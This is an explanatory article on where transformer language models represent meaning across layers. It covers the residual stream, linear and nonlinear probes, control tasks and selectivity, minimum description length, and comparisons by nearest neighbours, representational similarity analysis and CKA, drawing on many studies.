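# Semantic structure in the middle layers of transformer language models: what layer-by-layer studies show

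## What a transformer layer's vectors are

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The model turns each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and each layer in turn revises that vector. Many researchers have compared the layers, and a good number find that the middle ones represent meaning most clearly. How far that holds depends on what they measured, because researchers use "meaning" in several senses.

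### One sentence, layer by layer

A tokenizer first splits a sentence such as "Every square is a rectangle." into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. This sentence would usually become one token per word and one for the full stop, though rarer words are split into several tokens. The model then looks up each token's starting vector in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In the design that *Curved Inference* (2025) describes, word order has no effect until the attention step. Other models, such as the version that *Topological Steering* (2026) describes, mix in position information at the start. Position aside, "square" has the same starting vector in a geometry lesson as in a story about a market square.

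Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. At "rectangle", it brings in a weighted mix of what the earlier positions hold, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. In a decoder-only model, the usual type for text generation, a mask blocks each position from using anything to its right. Information can therefore flow from "square" to "rectangle" but not back, which is why this is called causal attention. The feed-forward network comes next and works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes this part as transforming features and retrieving facts.

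Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the rule in this form:

`h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + f_l`

Here `h_l` is the vector at one token position after layer l, and `h_(l-1)` is the vector that the layer received. `a_l` is the output of attention at that position, and `f_l` is the output of the feed-forward network. The feed-forward network receives `h_(l-1) + a_l`, so its input includes attention's output from the same layer. In the standard design, the model rescales the vector before passing it to attention or the feed-forward network, but does not rescale the running sum itself.

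Applying the rule repeatedly gives `h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + f_1) + ... + (a_l + f_l)`. The vector after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez and colleagues trace this view of the vector to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

After the last layer, number L, the model rescales the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix `W_U`, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

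`p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))`

The model does this at every position. At the token "a" in the example, the last vector should give a high score to "rectangle" or some other plausible noun. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream encodes little beyond the identity of the current token at the first layer, and the prediction can be read directly from it at the last layer. There is no obvious reason for the vector to hold the meaning of the sentence at either end, so if it holds that meaning at all, the layers in between are the natural place to look.

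Some recent models keep several parallel vectors per position instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of large models, describes this design, in which learned matrices mix the vectors from layer to layer. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most existing techniques assume a single vector per position and do not transfer directly to such models.

### The same space, but shifting directions

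Two vectors can be added only if they have the same number of entries, so every layer has to return d numbers, and the vectors of all layers are points in the same d-dimensional space. Researchers mostly use two measures to compare these points. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the points, which is the length of `a − b`. If both vectors have length 1, either measure can be computed from the other, since the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

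The vectors in a residual stream do not have length 1, so the choice between Euclidean distance and cosine matters. Lombardo and colleagues found that the updates grow steadily with depth and become up to ten times larger in the last layers. Euclidean distances between texts can grow there for reasons unrelated to meaning. Cosine ignores length, but a large component shared by all texts will push every cosine towards 1.

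A direction may not keep the same meaning from the first layer to the last, even though the space is the same throughout. What a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds its opposite, but later layers also add other vectors, which can change the direction of the total. Suppose that after layer 10, texts about geometry differ from texts about cooking by a step of length 1 along some direction u. If layer 11 adds a further difference of length 1 at right angles to u, the total difference points 45 degrees away from u, at a cosine of 0.71, although the original difference along u is still there.

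Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured a good deal of such turning. The study used pairs of sentences where one expresses a concept, such as formality, and the other does not. At each layer, the concept's direction is the difference between the two groups' average vectors, scaled to length 1. Henry compared the directions at the start and end of a zone of layers around a peak in how well the groups separate. Across 17 concepts and 29 models, the mean cosine between them was only 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have left it near 0.97. Because Henry estimates the direction separately at each layer, "rotation" here means a difference between those estimates.

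Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, did something similar with 201 mathematical concepts in four models and found a slower drift, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers. Gangloff also made sham concepts from randomly chosen texts, and these drifted just as fast. This suggests that the drift is more likely a change in the stream as a whole than part of how a particular concept forms. The relations between concepts hardly changed. Tables of the similarity between every pair of concepts agreed at 0.98 to 0.99 from one layer to another, though Gangloff warns that using the same texts at every layer may inflate the figure.

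A researcher can compare distances between vectors within one layer, then check whether the same pattern appears in the next. Using a direction from one layer in another is riskier. Classifiers trained separately for each layer can still do well. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports near-perfect decoding even though the direction that separates the classes changes substantially between layers.

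Individual coordinates are also unreliable reference points. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream depends on its particular axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the computation unchanged. In practice, some coordinates do stand out, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

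### Relative depth and pooling

Layer 16 is past the middle of a 28-layer model but only a quarter of the way through a 64-layer one, so researchers often give a layer's relative depth, which is its number as a percentage of all layers. Gangloff's main results come from layer 16 of 28 and layer 36 of 64, at relative depths of 57% and 56%.

Describing a layer's position as a percentage of depth is convenient but can mislead. Lombardo and colleagues divided eight models into three phases according to where the stream holds information about the next token. The middle phase took up 59% of the layers on average. It was longer in deeper models, while the opening and closing phases kept roughly the same number of layers. So a layer at 15% depth may be in the opening phase of a shallow model but in the middle phase of a deep one.

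A layer holds a vector for each token, but most questions about meaning concern whole sentences or texts. Pooling turns the many vectors into one. Last-token pooling takes the vector at the final position because, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, causal attention gives only the final token of the prompt access to all the others. In the example, the vector at "square" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention rectangles or traffic. Mean pooling averages the vectors at all positions, including those that reflect only part of the text.

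The last token can draw on all the earlier ones, but its vector isn't necessarily the better summary, because it is also used to predict the next token. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared mean pooling with last-token pooling on search tasks, scoring how well each ranked relevant documents from 0 to 100. With Mistral-7B on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, mean pooling scored 42.10 and last-token pooling 0.35. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the scores were 45.66 and 10.66. The paper also proves upper limits on how strongly an early token can affect each summary. The limit for the last vector depends on a single mixing weight, while the limit for the mean depends on all positions. Since these are only upper limits, the experiments are stronger evidence.

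Gangloff's figures show that mean pooling also has a weakness. Each figure is the probability that a text about a concept scores higher on that concept than a text about something else, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Layer of R1-Qwen-7B | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 27 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

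The mean of the token vectors scores 0.91 before the first layer. It is then just an average over the words in the text, and texts about rings and groups use different words from texts about graphs, so most of the apparent success comes from vocabulary. The last token's vector starts at chance, so its rise to 0.77 reflects what the layers have added. Two studies of the same layer can easily get different results because they pooled the vectors differently.

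### Four tests of "containing meaning"

When researchers write that a layer contains or encodes meaning, they may have any of four findings in mind:

- extraction: a classifier can recover some property of the text from the layer's vectors;
- proximity: texts that are close in meaning have vectors that lie close together;
- invariance: the vector, or some identifiable part of it, stays the same when the wording or the language changes;
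- use: the model's output depends on the information.

A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another. "Every square is a rectangle" is true and "Every rectangle is a square" is false, but they contain the same words. If the model brings in word order only through attention, the mean of the starting vectors is identical for both sentences. A classifier could use that mean to tell that the text is about shapes, but no method could use it to tell which shape includes the other.

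Now suppose that a middle layer encodes the difference. For simplicity, let its vectors have three numbers, with (10, 10, 1) for the true sentence and (10, 10, −1) for the false one. Their cosine is 0.99 and their distance is 2. A paraphrase of the true sentence, "All squares are rectangles", gets (10, 6, 1), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the original and a distance of 4. The false sentence is closer to the original by both measures, so the layer fails on proximity. It passes on extraction because a classifier only has to check the sign of the third number, which stays the same in the paraphrase even though the second number changes.

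The numbers are invented, but Gangloff found a similar split in real models. The vectors for mathematical structures reflected how closely two structures are related, but measures of which one includes the other stayed at chance level. Yet a classifier on the same models' activations could detect whether an object is an instance of a structure, which is a closely related one-way relation. Gangloff attributes the failure to how researchers usually build concept vectors. A variant built from questions about objects, and taken at the token that names the object, did reflect inclusion.

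*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) studies invariance by separating the directions in which the vectors of paraphrases differ from those in which the vectors of texts with different meanings differ. Changes of meaning fell largely outside the paraphrase directions, and the stable structure appeared only in certain ranges of layers. This kind of invariance claim concerns only part of the vector, so it is weaker than the claim that paraphrases have identical vectors.

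Use is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires an intervention. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models on strings of nested brackets. A classifier could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the classifier relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket to its opening partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1 point. The model may still use the deleted directions, since further interventions suggested that they help attention find the right bracket.

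The same result appears in a larger model, but is less extreme. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a classifier that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the classifier flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So the model used some of what the classifier had picked up, but the classifier's accuracy could not show which part.

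The intervention must also affect the model's output to be evidence that the model uses the direction. Henry found that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two groups of sentences by 66% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by less than 0.1%. This shows that the direction matters to the geometry of the residual stream, but not whether removing it would change what the model writes.

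## Classifiers trained on each layer

To test whether information can be extracted from a layer, researchers usually freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, on that layer's vectors. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Much of the argument that some layers handle grammar and others handle meaning rests on these curves, which are easy to misread.

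### Building a probe

Suppose the question is where in a model the vector for "apple" shows most clearly that apples are edible. In an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 28 layers, a researcher went about it like this:

1. Collect labelled texts. The researcher took 300 objects and 20 properties from public data on which object has which property, and turned each object into a short text such as "An apple".
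2. Run every text through the model and store the vector at the last token after each layer.
3. For each layer and property, train a classifier on five sixths of the objects.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining sixth, repeat until every object has had its turn in the test set, and plot the average against depth.

The classifiers must be tested on new objects because their accuracy on the training objects would be near perfect at every layer. A vector in this model has about 3,000 numbers, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate 250 points under almost any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on new objects peaked in layers 2 to 7, at relative depths of 7% to 25%, then fell, and rose again in the last layers.

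A linear probe multiplies the vector by a matrix and turns the results into probabilities:

`p = softmax(W · h_l + b)`

`W` has one row of weights for each possible label, and `b` is a list of constants. For a yes-or-no property, the probe only has to find which side of a flat boundary the vector lies on. If the property is a number, such as a year, researchers drop the softmax and fit the weights by ridge regression. With the stored vectors as the rows of a matrix `A` and the correct values in `Y`, the solution is

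`W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY`

where `I` is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large weights.

A nonlinear probe puts another step in between:

`p = softmax(W_2 · ReLU(W_1 · h_l))`

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine conditions. For example, it can learn a label that applies when exactly one of two coordinates is positive, which no flat boundary can separate from the other cases. The probe can also compute more of the answer itself.

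### Grammar before meaning in BERT

The best-known layer order comes from BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in hidden words and has no causal mask, so each position can use the words on both sides. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed its 24-layer version on eight labelling tasks. They did not rely on a separate classifier for each layer, because several layers may share the information about a phrase and later layers may discard it. Instead, they gave each probe a weighted sum of all layers:

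`h = γ · (s_0 h_0 + s_1 h_1 + ... + s_L h_L)`

The weights `s` add up to 1, γ is an overall scale, and training sets both along with the rest of the probe. The average of the layer numbers, weighted by `s`, gives a typical layer for the task. Tenney and colleagues also gave the probe layer 0 only, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score.

Both measures placed part of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The "pipeline" in the title refers to older language software, which carried out these steps in much the same order.

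The order holds only on average. For some semantic tasks, the weights were almost even across the layers, so BERT did not represent the answer in any particular place. The two measures also gave different depths, with most of the improvement in layers 1 to 7 but the largest weights in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to the many cases that a probe can predict from shallow statistics. Individual sentences did not always follow the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place and changed this to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified it as the one being "smoked".

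*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT, though information about part of speech is more spread out than the peaks suggest. According to *A Matter of Framing* (2020), the finding that meaning follows grammar depends on the choice of linguistic theory. Semantic roles from PropBank, the scheme most closely tied to syntax, fit the pattern, but results for other descriptions of meaning do not.

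### Places and dates

The BERT tasks all concern sentence structure, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed for facts about the world. They fed news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks to Llama-2 and Pythia, two families of decoder-only models, and stored the vector at the last token of each input. They then used ridge regression on these vectors to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for the rest.

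Each probe's score was R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% depth in Llama-2-70B, a linear probe reached 0.911 for the locations of places around the world, 0.835 for the years in which historical figures died, and only 0.359 for locations within New York City. A nonlinear probe did little better on the first two, with 0.926 and 0.839, and worse on New York, with 0.312. A linear probe could therefore recover the relevant information by the middle of the model. Because R² stayed level after that, these results do not show that the middle layers are a better place to look than the later ones.

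Gurnee and Tegmark note that the vectors behind their map might only record which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the training data and place every city at its country's centre. The resulting map would look good even though the model had no representation of space.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their location probes by leaving out one country at a time during training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the rest of the map, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that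 the model represents location itself, and note that the vectors could still hold a hierarchy of regions that cuts across national borders.

The result also depends on the input. Putting ten random tokens before a name made the predictions clearly worse, and for headlines the vector at an added full stop worked better than the one at the last word. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a more flexible probe to the same data, fitting several curved functions of a date or location instead of predicting the number directly. The probe recovered structures for both time and space at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, halfway through the model.

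### Newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, across six languages. They trained probes to identify either a word's dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share, or its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the earliest layers and were less accurate in deeper layers. The largest drop was in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for inflection stayed at about 0.9 to 1.0 across all layers in English, and at about 0.8 to 0.9 in Turkish.

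Word identity fades across the layers, which fits the older view that a model moves from the words themselves to something more abstract. Inflection fits this view less well because it is not tied to a particular layer. Li and Subramani also warn against comparing the two curves too closely. The classifier has far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from, and rare words account for most of the errors, so the greater difficulty of identifying dictionary forms may explain part of the difference.

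*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 papers on grammar more generally. Of these, 56 used probes and reported which layers they worked best on, most often the middle ones. These studies typically found that grammar was stronger in the middle layers but still present elsewhere, and they drew the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places. The agreement is also less broad than the number of papers suggests, because BERT and its variants supplied 58% of all the results in the review and 69% of the papers dealt only with English.

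Meaning is harder to place, since the best layer depends on how much of the text a property involves. In the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, properties of single objects were clearest in layers 2 to 7, and relations between two items, such as whether an object is likely to appear in a given scene, were clearest in layers 8 to 12. Analogies between four items, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", peaked in layers 10 to 15, which include the middle of the model. When about 100 words of filler followed the same items and the probe had to use the last filler word, the peaks moved deeper. A late peak can therefore reflect how far the model has carried information through the text rather than how abstract that information is.

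The pattern was more complicated in larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B, classifier performance on both relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. Both peaks were in the first half of the model's 80 layers. Qwen-2.5-72B showed the same two-peak pattern, but DeepSeek-V2.5 did not.

The early order has partly held up as a tendency. Word identity is strongest in the first layers, and properties that involve several words tend to peak later than properties of one word. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found similar evidence by comparing sentence vectors without training probes. In DeepSeek-V3, meaning was clearest in the central layers, while grammar was prominent over a wider range. The stages overlap, and Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, conclude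 from earlier probing work that the most informative layer can depend on the feature, the architecture and the intended use.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training and not from anything the model worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For part of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Square" might always count as a verb and "rectangle" always as an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define selectivity as

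`selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels`

They tested it on ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. The figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
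| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags. But it also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Reducing the probe to ten hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags and makes it much more selective.

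The linear probe trained on layer 1 is more accurate than the one trained on layer 2, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which would help a probe predict part of speech because most words usually keep the same one across sentences. A small lead in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one layer represents grammar better than another.

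Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of holding probes back. If the aim is to find out how much information a vector contains about a property, they argue, the best probe is simply the one that predicts it most accurately, because a weaker one underestimates the amount. They also show that a model's vectors cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself:

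`I(T; vectors) ≤ I(T; sentence)`

Here `I` is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and `T` is the grammatical label. The model computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so this computation can lose information about `T` but not add any. Attention can give the vector at one position more information about its context, but it cannot increase the total information in the vectors at all positions together.

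This argument is correct, but it also means that a layer-by-layer study needs some limit on the probe. Because no layer can add to the information in the sentence, later layers can mainly make that information easier to extract. An unlimited probe could undo the model's processing and miss that change. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction.

Description length offers one. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine two people who both have the vectors, while only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both people train the same probe on all the labels so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total cost is

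`L = t_1 · log2 K − Σ log2 p(y_i | h_i)`

Each of the `t_1` labels in the first block takes `log2 K` bits to send, where `K` is the number of possible values, because no probe has been trained yet. Each later label `y_i` takes few bits if the current probe gave it a high probability `p`. When the rule linking representations to labels is simple, the probe learns it from a few examples, and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

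On layer 1 of ELMo, Voita and Titov's large nonlinear probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, a modest difference. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Description length therefore separates grammar from memorisation without the probe's size having to be tuned. The best layer still depends on the measure used, because the description length for real tags rose to 115 kilobits at layer 2, which makes layer 1 better, whereas layer 2 was better by selectivity.

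*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. In the paper, a prompt-based probe got 74.48% of random tags right, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. A vector that clearly identifies its word makes the random tags easier to learn, so low selectivity can reflect the vector as well as the probe.

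Li and Subramani found selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the dictionary form, and they attribute the probes' high accuracy on dictionary forms in early layers mostly to surface correlations. But their control task gives each word form a random label, so a probe can do well on it by recognising the word form, which is also most of what it needs to find the dictionary form. Accuracy on the two tasks would therefore be close even if the early layers identified every word perfectly. As Barez and colleagues put it, low selectivity means that researchers cannot tell what the probe has used, so it does not show that the property is missing.

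### When the probe reads something else

Even a selective probe may pick up a different property that correlates with the one being studied. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of a probe for grammatical category. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe can identify the word and infer the category from that.

Shen and colleagues address this problem by reconstructing the model's vector for a word from known features of the word, such as its grammatical role and a fixed vector for its general meaning, instead of predicting the features from the model's vector. They then remove one group of features and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In BERT, removing the grammatical features made it worse even when the word features were still there, so the vectors reflect grammar beyond what word identity explains. Removing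 the word features worsened it more, but they advise caution about this ranking because it also depends on how rich each group of features is.

The method can also show how much of the variation in a layer's vectors a property explains, which classifier accuracy does not show. Shen and colleagues could still decode speech sounds from the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, although those sounds explained almost none of the variation in those layers.

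Researchers can also design a control task to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Vectors from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

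### Why a flat curve gives no location

Suppose layer 10 of a 28-layer model computes that a sentence is about the past and adds this to the residual stream. The addition normally stays there, so a probe can also read it from any later layer. The curve jumps at layer 10 and then stays flat, although layers 11 to 28 contributed nothing to the result. If the starting vector already encodes the property, as the vector for "walked" encodes past tense, the curve may be flat from the beginning. Li and Subramani's curve for inflection is flat in this way, and it would look much the same whether or not the later layers processed tense.

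A rise in a probe's accuracy across layers shows where a property becomes readable to that probe, but not necessarily which layer computed it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes that predict how many tokens Qwen3-4B has yet to write. Their error fell mostly in the middle third of the layers and hardly changed in the upper third. A probe with access to all layers beat every single-layer probe, so no single layer held all the useful information. Earlier work on the same kind of prediction had found layers 8 to 15 most informative, and the paper treats the location as dependent on the set-up.

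Layers can differ in importance even when the accuracy curve is flat. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a probe could read part of speech at every layer of BERT with more than 80% accuracy, but removing that information harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 11 of 12. When the input hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing it mattered most around layers 3 and 12.

One way to narrow down the location is to probe what a layer adds and not the running sum. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between neighbouring layers:

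`Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l`

Probing only a layer's update removes much of the information that was already in the stream. The probes had to identify an abstract rule. They were trained on examples in one vocabulary and tested on examples in another, which makes it harder to succeed by recognising particular words. But a layer can copy or strengthen information from an earlier layer, so if a probe can identify the rule from a layer's update, the layer wrote that information but was not necessarily the first to compute it.

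Reporting the best layer also risks overstating accuracy, because with enough layers one of them will do well by chance. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether models know who is supposed to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". They used 48 items and reported the best probe across all layers and several combinations of token vectors, which they acknowledge makes the scores optimistic. On the hardest questions, the best probe for a small Qwen3 model reached 90% accuracy, while the model itself answered only 25% correctly. Probe accuracy stayed high up to the last layers, so the correct answer could still be read close to the output.

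## Nearest neighbours and similarity between vectors

Researchers compare distances between vectors to test whether texts with similar meanings lie close together, which high probe accuracy does not show. This comparison involves no training, so it avoids the problem of a probe learning the task itself. However, a single coordinate can dominate the distances, and some vectors are close to almost all the others.

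### Comparing lists of neighbours

A neighbourhood analysis usually has four steps:

1. Choose a set of items, such as 2,000 news articles.
2. Run each item through the model and extract one vector for it from the layer in question.
3. For each item, rank all the others by distance and keep the k closest.
4. Repeat this for another layer or another model, and count how many neighbours appear in both lists.

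The average share of common neighbours is the neighbourhood overlap:

`overlap(l, m) = (1/n) · Σ_i |N_l(i) ∩ N_m(i)| / k`

Here `n` is the number of items, and `N_l(i)` is the list of the k nearest neighbours of item i at layer l.

Suppose k is 5 and the items are single words. At layer 10, the neighbours of "square" are "rectangle", "triangle", "polygon", "rhombus" and "cube". At layer 20, they are "rectangle", "triangle", "polygon", "plaza" and "market". Three words are in both lists, so the overlap for "square" is 3/5, or 0.6. If a second word keeps four of its neighbours and a third keeps two, the average overlap for the three words is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. The order within each list does not affect the overlap, although information imbalance, a related measure in the next section, does use the ranks.

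An overlap of 0.6 measures how much the neighbourhoods changed, but not whether they became more or less meaningful. To assess that, a researcher can count how many of a word's neighbours share its label. If "plaza" and "market" are labelled "place" and the other words, including "square", are labelled "shape", all five neighbours of "square" share its label at layer 10 but only three do at layer 20. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, compared neighbours both between layers and with labels in transformers trained on proteins and images. In the first 40% of the protein models' layers, adjacent layers shared only about half of their neighbours. In the larger protein models, the share then rose to over 90% and stayed there for many layers. These figures may not apply to models trained on text.

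The result also depends on which items can be neighbours. If the set contains no other shapes, "square" still has five nearest neighbours, but none is close in meaning. An earlier study compared language models with an image model on 1,024 captioned images and found that better language models agreed more with the image model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with a million candidates and found a weaker trend.

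### The same neighbours in different models

Two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes, so the distance between a vector in one model and a vector in the other can't be measured directly. Neighbour lists contain only items, so lists from the two models can be compared. Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment applies the overlap formula to layers from two models.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, applied this method to 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took the vector at the last token of each of 2,048 web texts and compared the vectors' ten nearest neighbours, as measured by cosine similarity.

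One of the texts advertised training sessions for ice climbers. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in Llama-3.1-8B (at layer 10) and Gemma-2-9B (at layer 20), although different companies had trained the two models. These seven included a report about a Swedish prosecutor and a quiz on a baking programme, and many of them ended by asking readers to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma, the models shared six neighbours, none of which had been on Llama's list at layer 10. Wolfram and Schein could find no obvious feature common to these six. Two models can therefore give a text the same neighbours even when those neighbours have little to do with its meaning.

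In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths had more similar neighbour lists on average than layers at different depths. The correspondence is only approximate, since in the climbing example, layer 10 of Llama's 32 layers is 31% of the way through the model, while layer 20 of Gemma's 42 is 48% of the way through. When Wolfram and Schein compared an 80-layer model with a 32-layer one, the early layers matched almost one to one, but many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller one. They suggest that early layers handle basic parsing, which a model of any size needs, while the middle layers do more optional work.

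Middle layers were about as similar across models as early layers and late layers were, so agreement between models is not a reason to prefer the middle layers.

### Comparing all the similarities at once

Neighbour lists ignore everything except the closest items. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, uses every pair. A researcher calculates the similarity `S(i,j)` between items i and j in each space, and then the correlation between the two sets of numbers:

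`r = corr(S_1(i,j), S_2(i,j))` over all pairs with i < j

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare vectors with word associations and to compare eight models with one another. Their 5,000 nouns form about 12.5 million pairs, of which they sampled 500,000. On average, the similarities in one model correlated at 0.74 with the combined similarities of the other seven. The same comparison gave a neighbourhood overlap of 0.51 to 0.56, depending on k. The two measures have different scales, so the lower figure does not mean that the models agree less about close neighbours than about the overall layout.

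Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also compares similarities between items, but uses dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. The vectors from one space form the rows of a matrix X, and the vectors for the same items in the other space form the rows of Y. After subtracting the mean of each column, the researcher calculates

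`CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)`

where `‖ ‖` is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of items, of their dot product in one space times their dot product in the other. It is large if the same pairs have large dot products in both. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because dot products grow with length, long vectors affect CKA more than short ones.

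The measures differ in which changes to the vectors affect the result. In this table, the neighbour lists and the representational similarity analysis use cosine similarity without correction.

| Change to the vectors in one space | Neighbour lists | Representational similarity analysis | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all of them together | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply all of them by the same positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
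| Make some longer without turning them | No effect | No effect | Changes the score |
| Add the same vector to all of them | Can change the lists | Changes the score | No effect |
| Stretch one coordinate | Can change the lists | Changes the score | Changes the score |
| Change the angles but keep the same k neighbours | No effect | Changes the score | Changes the score |

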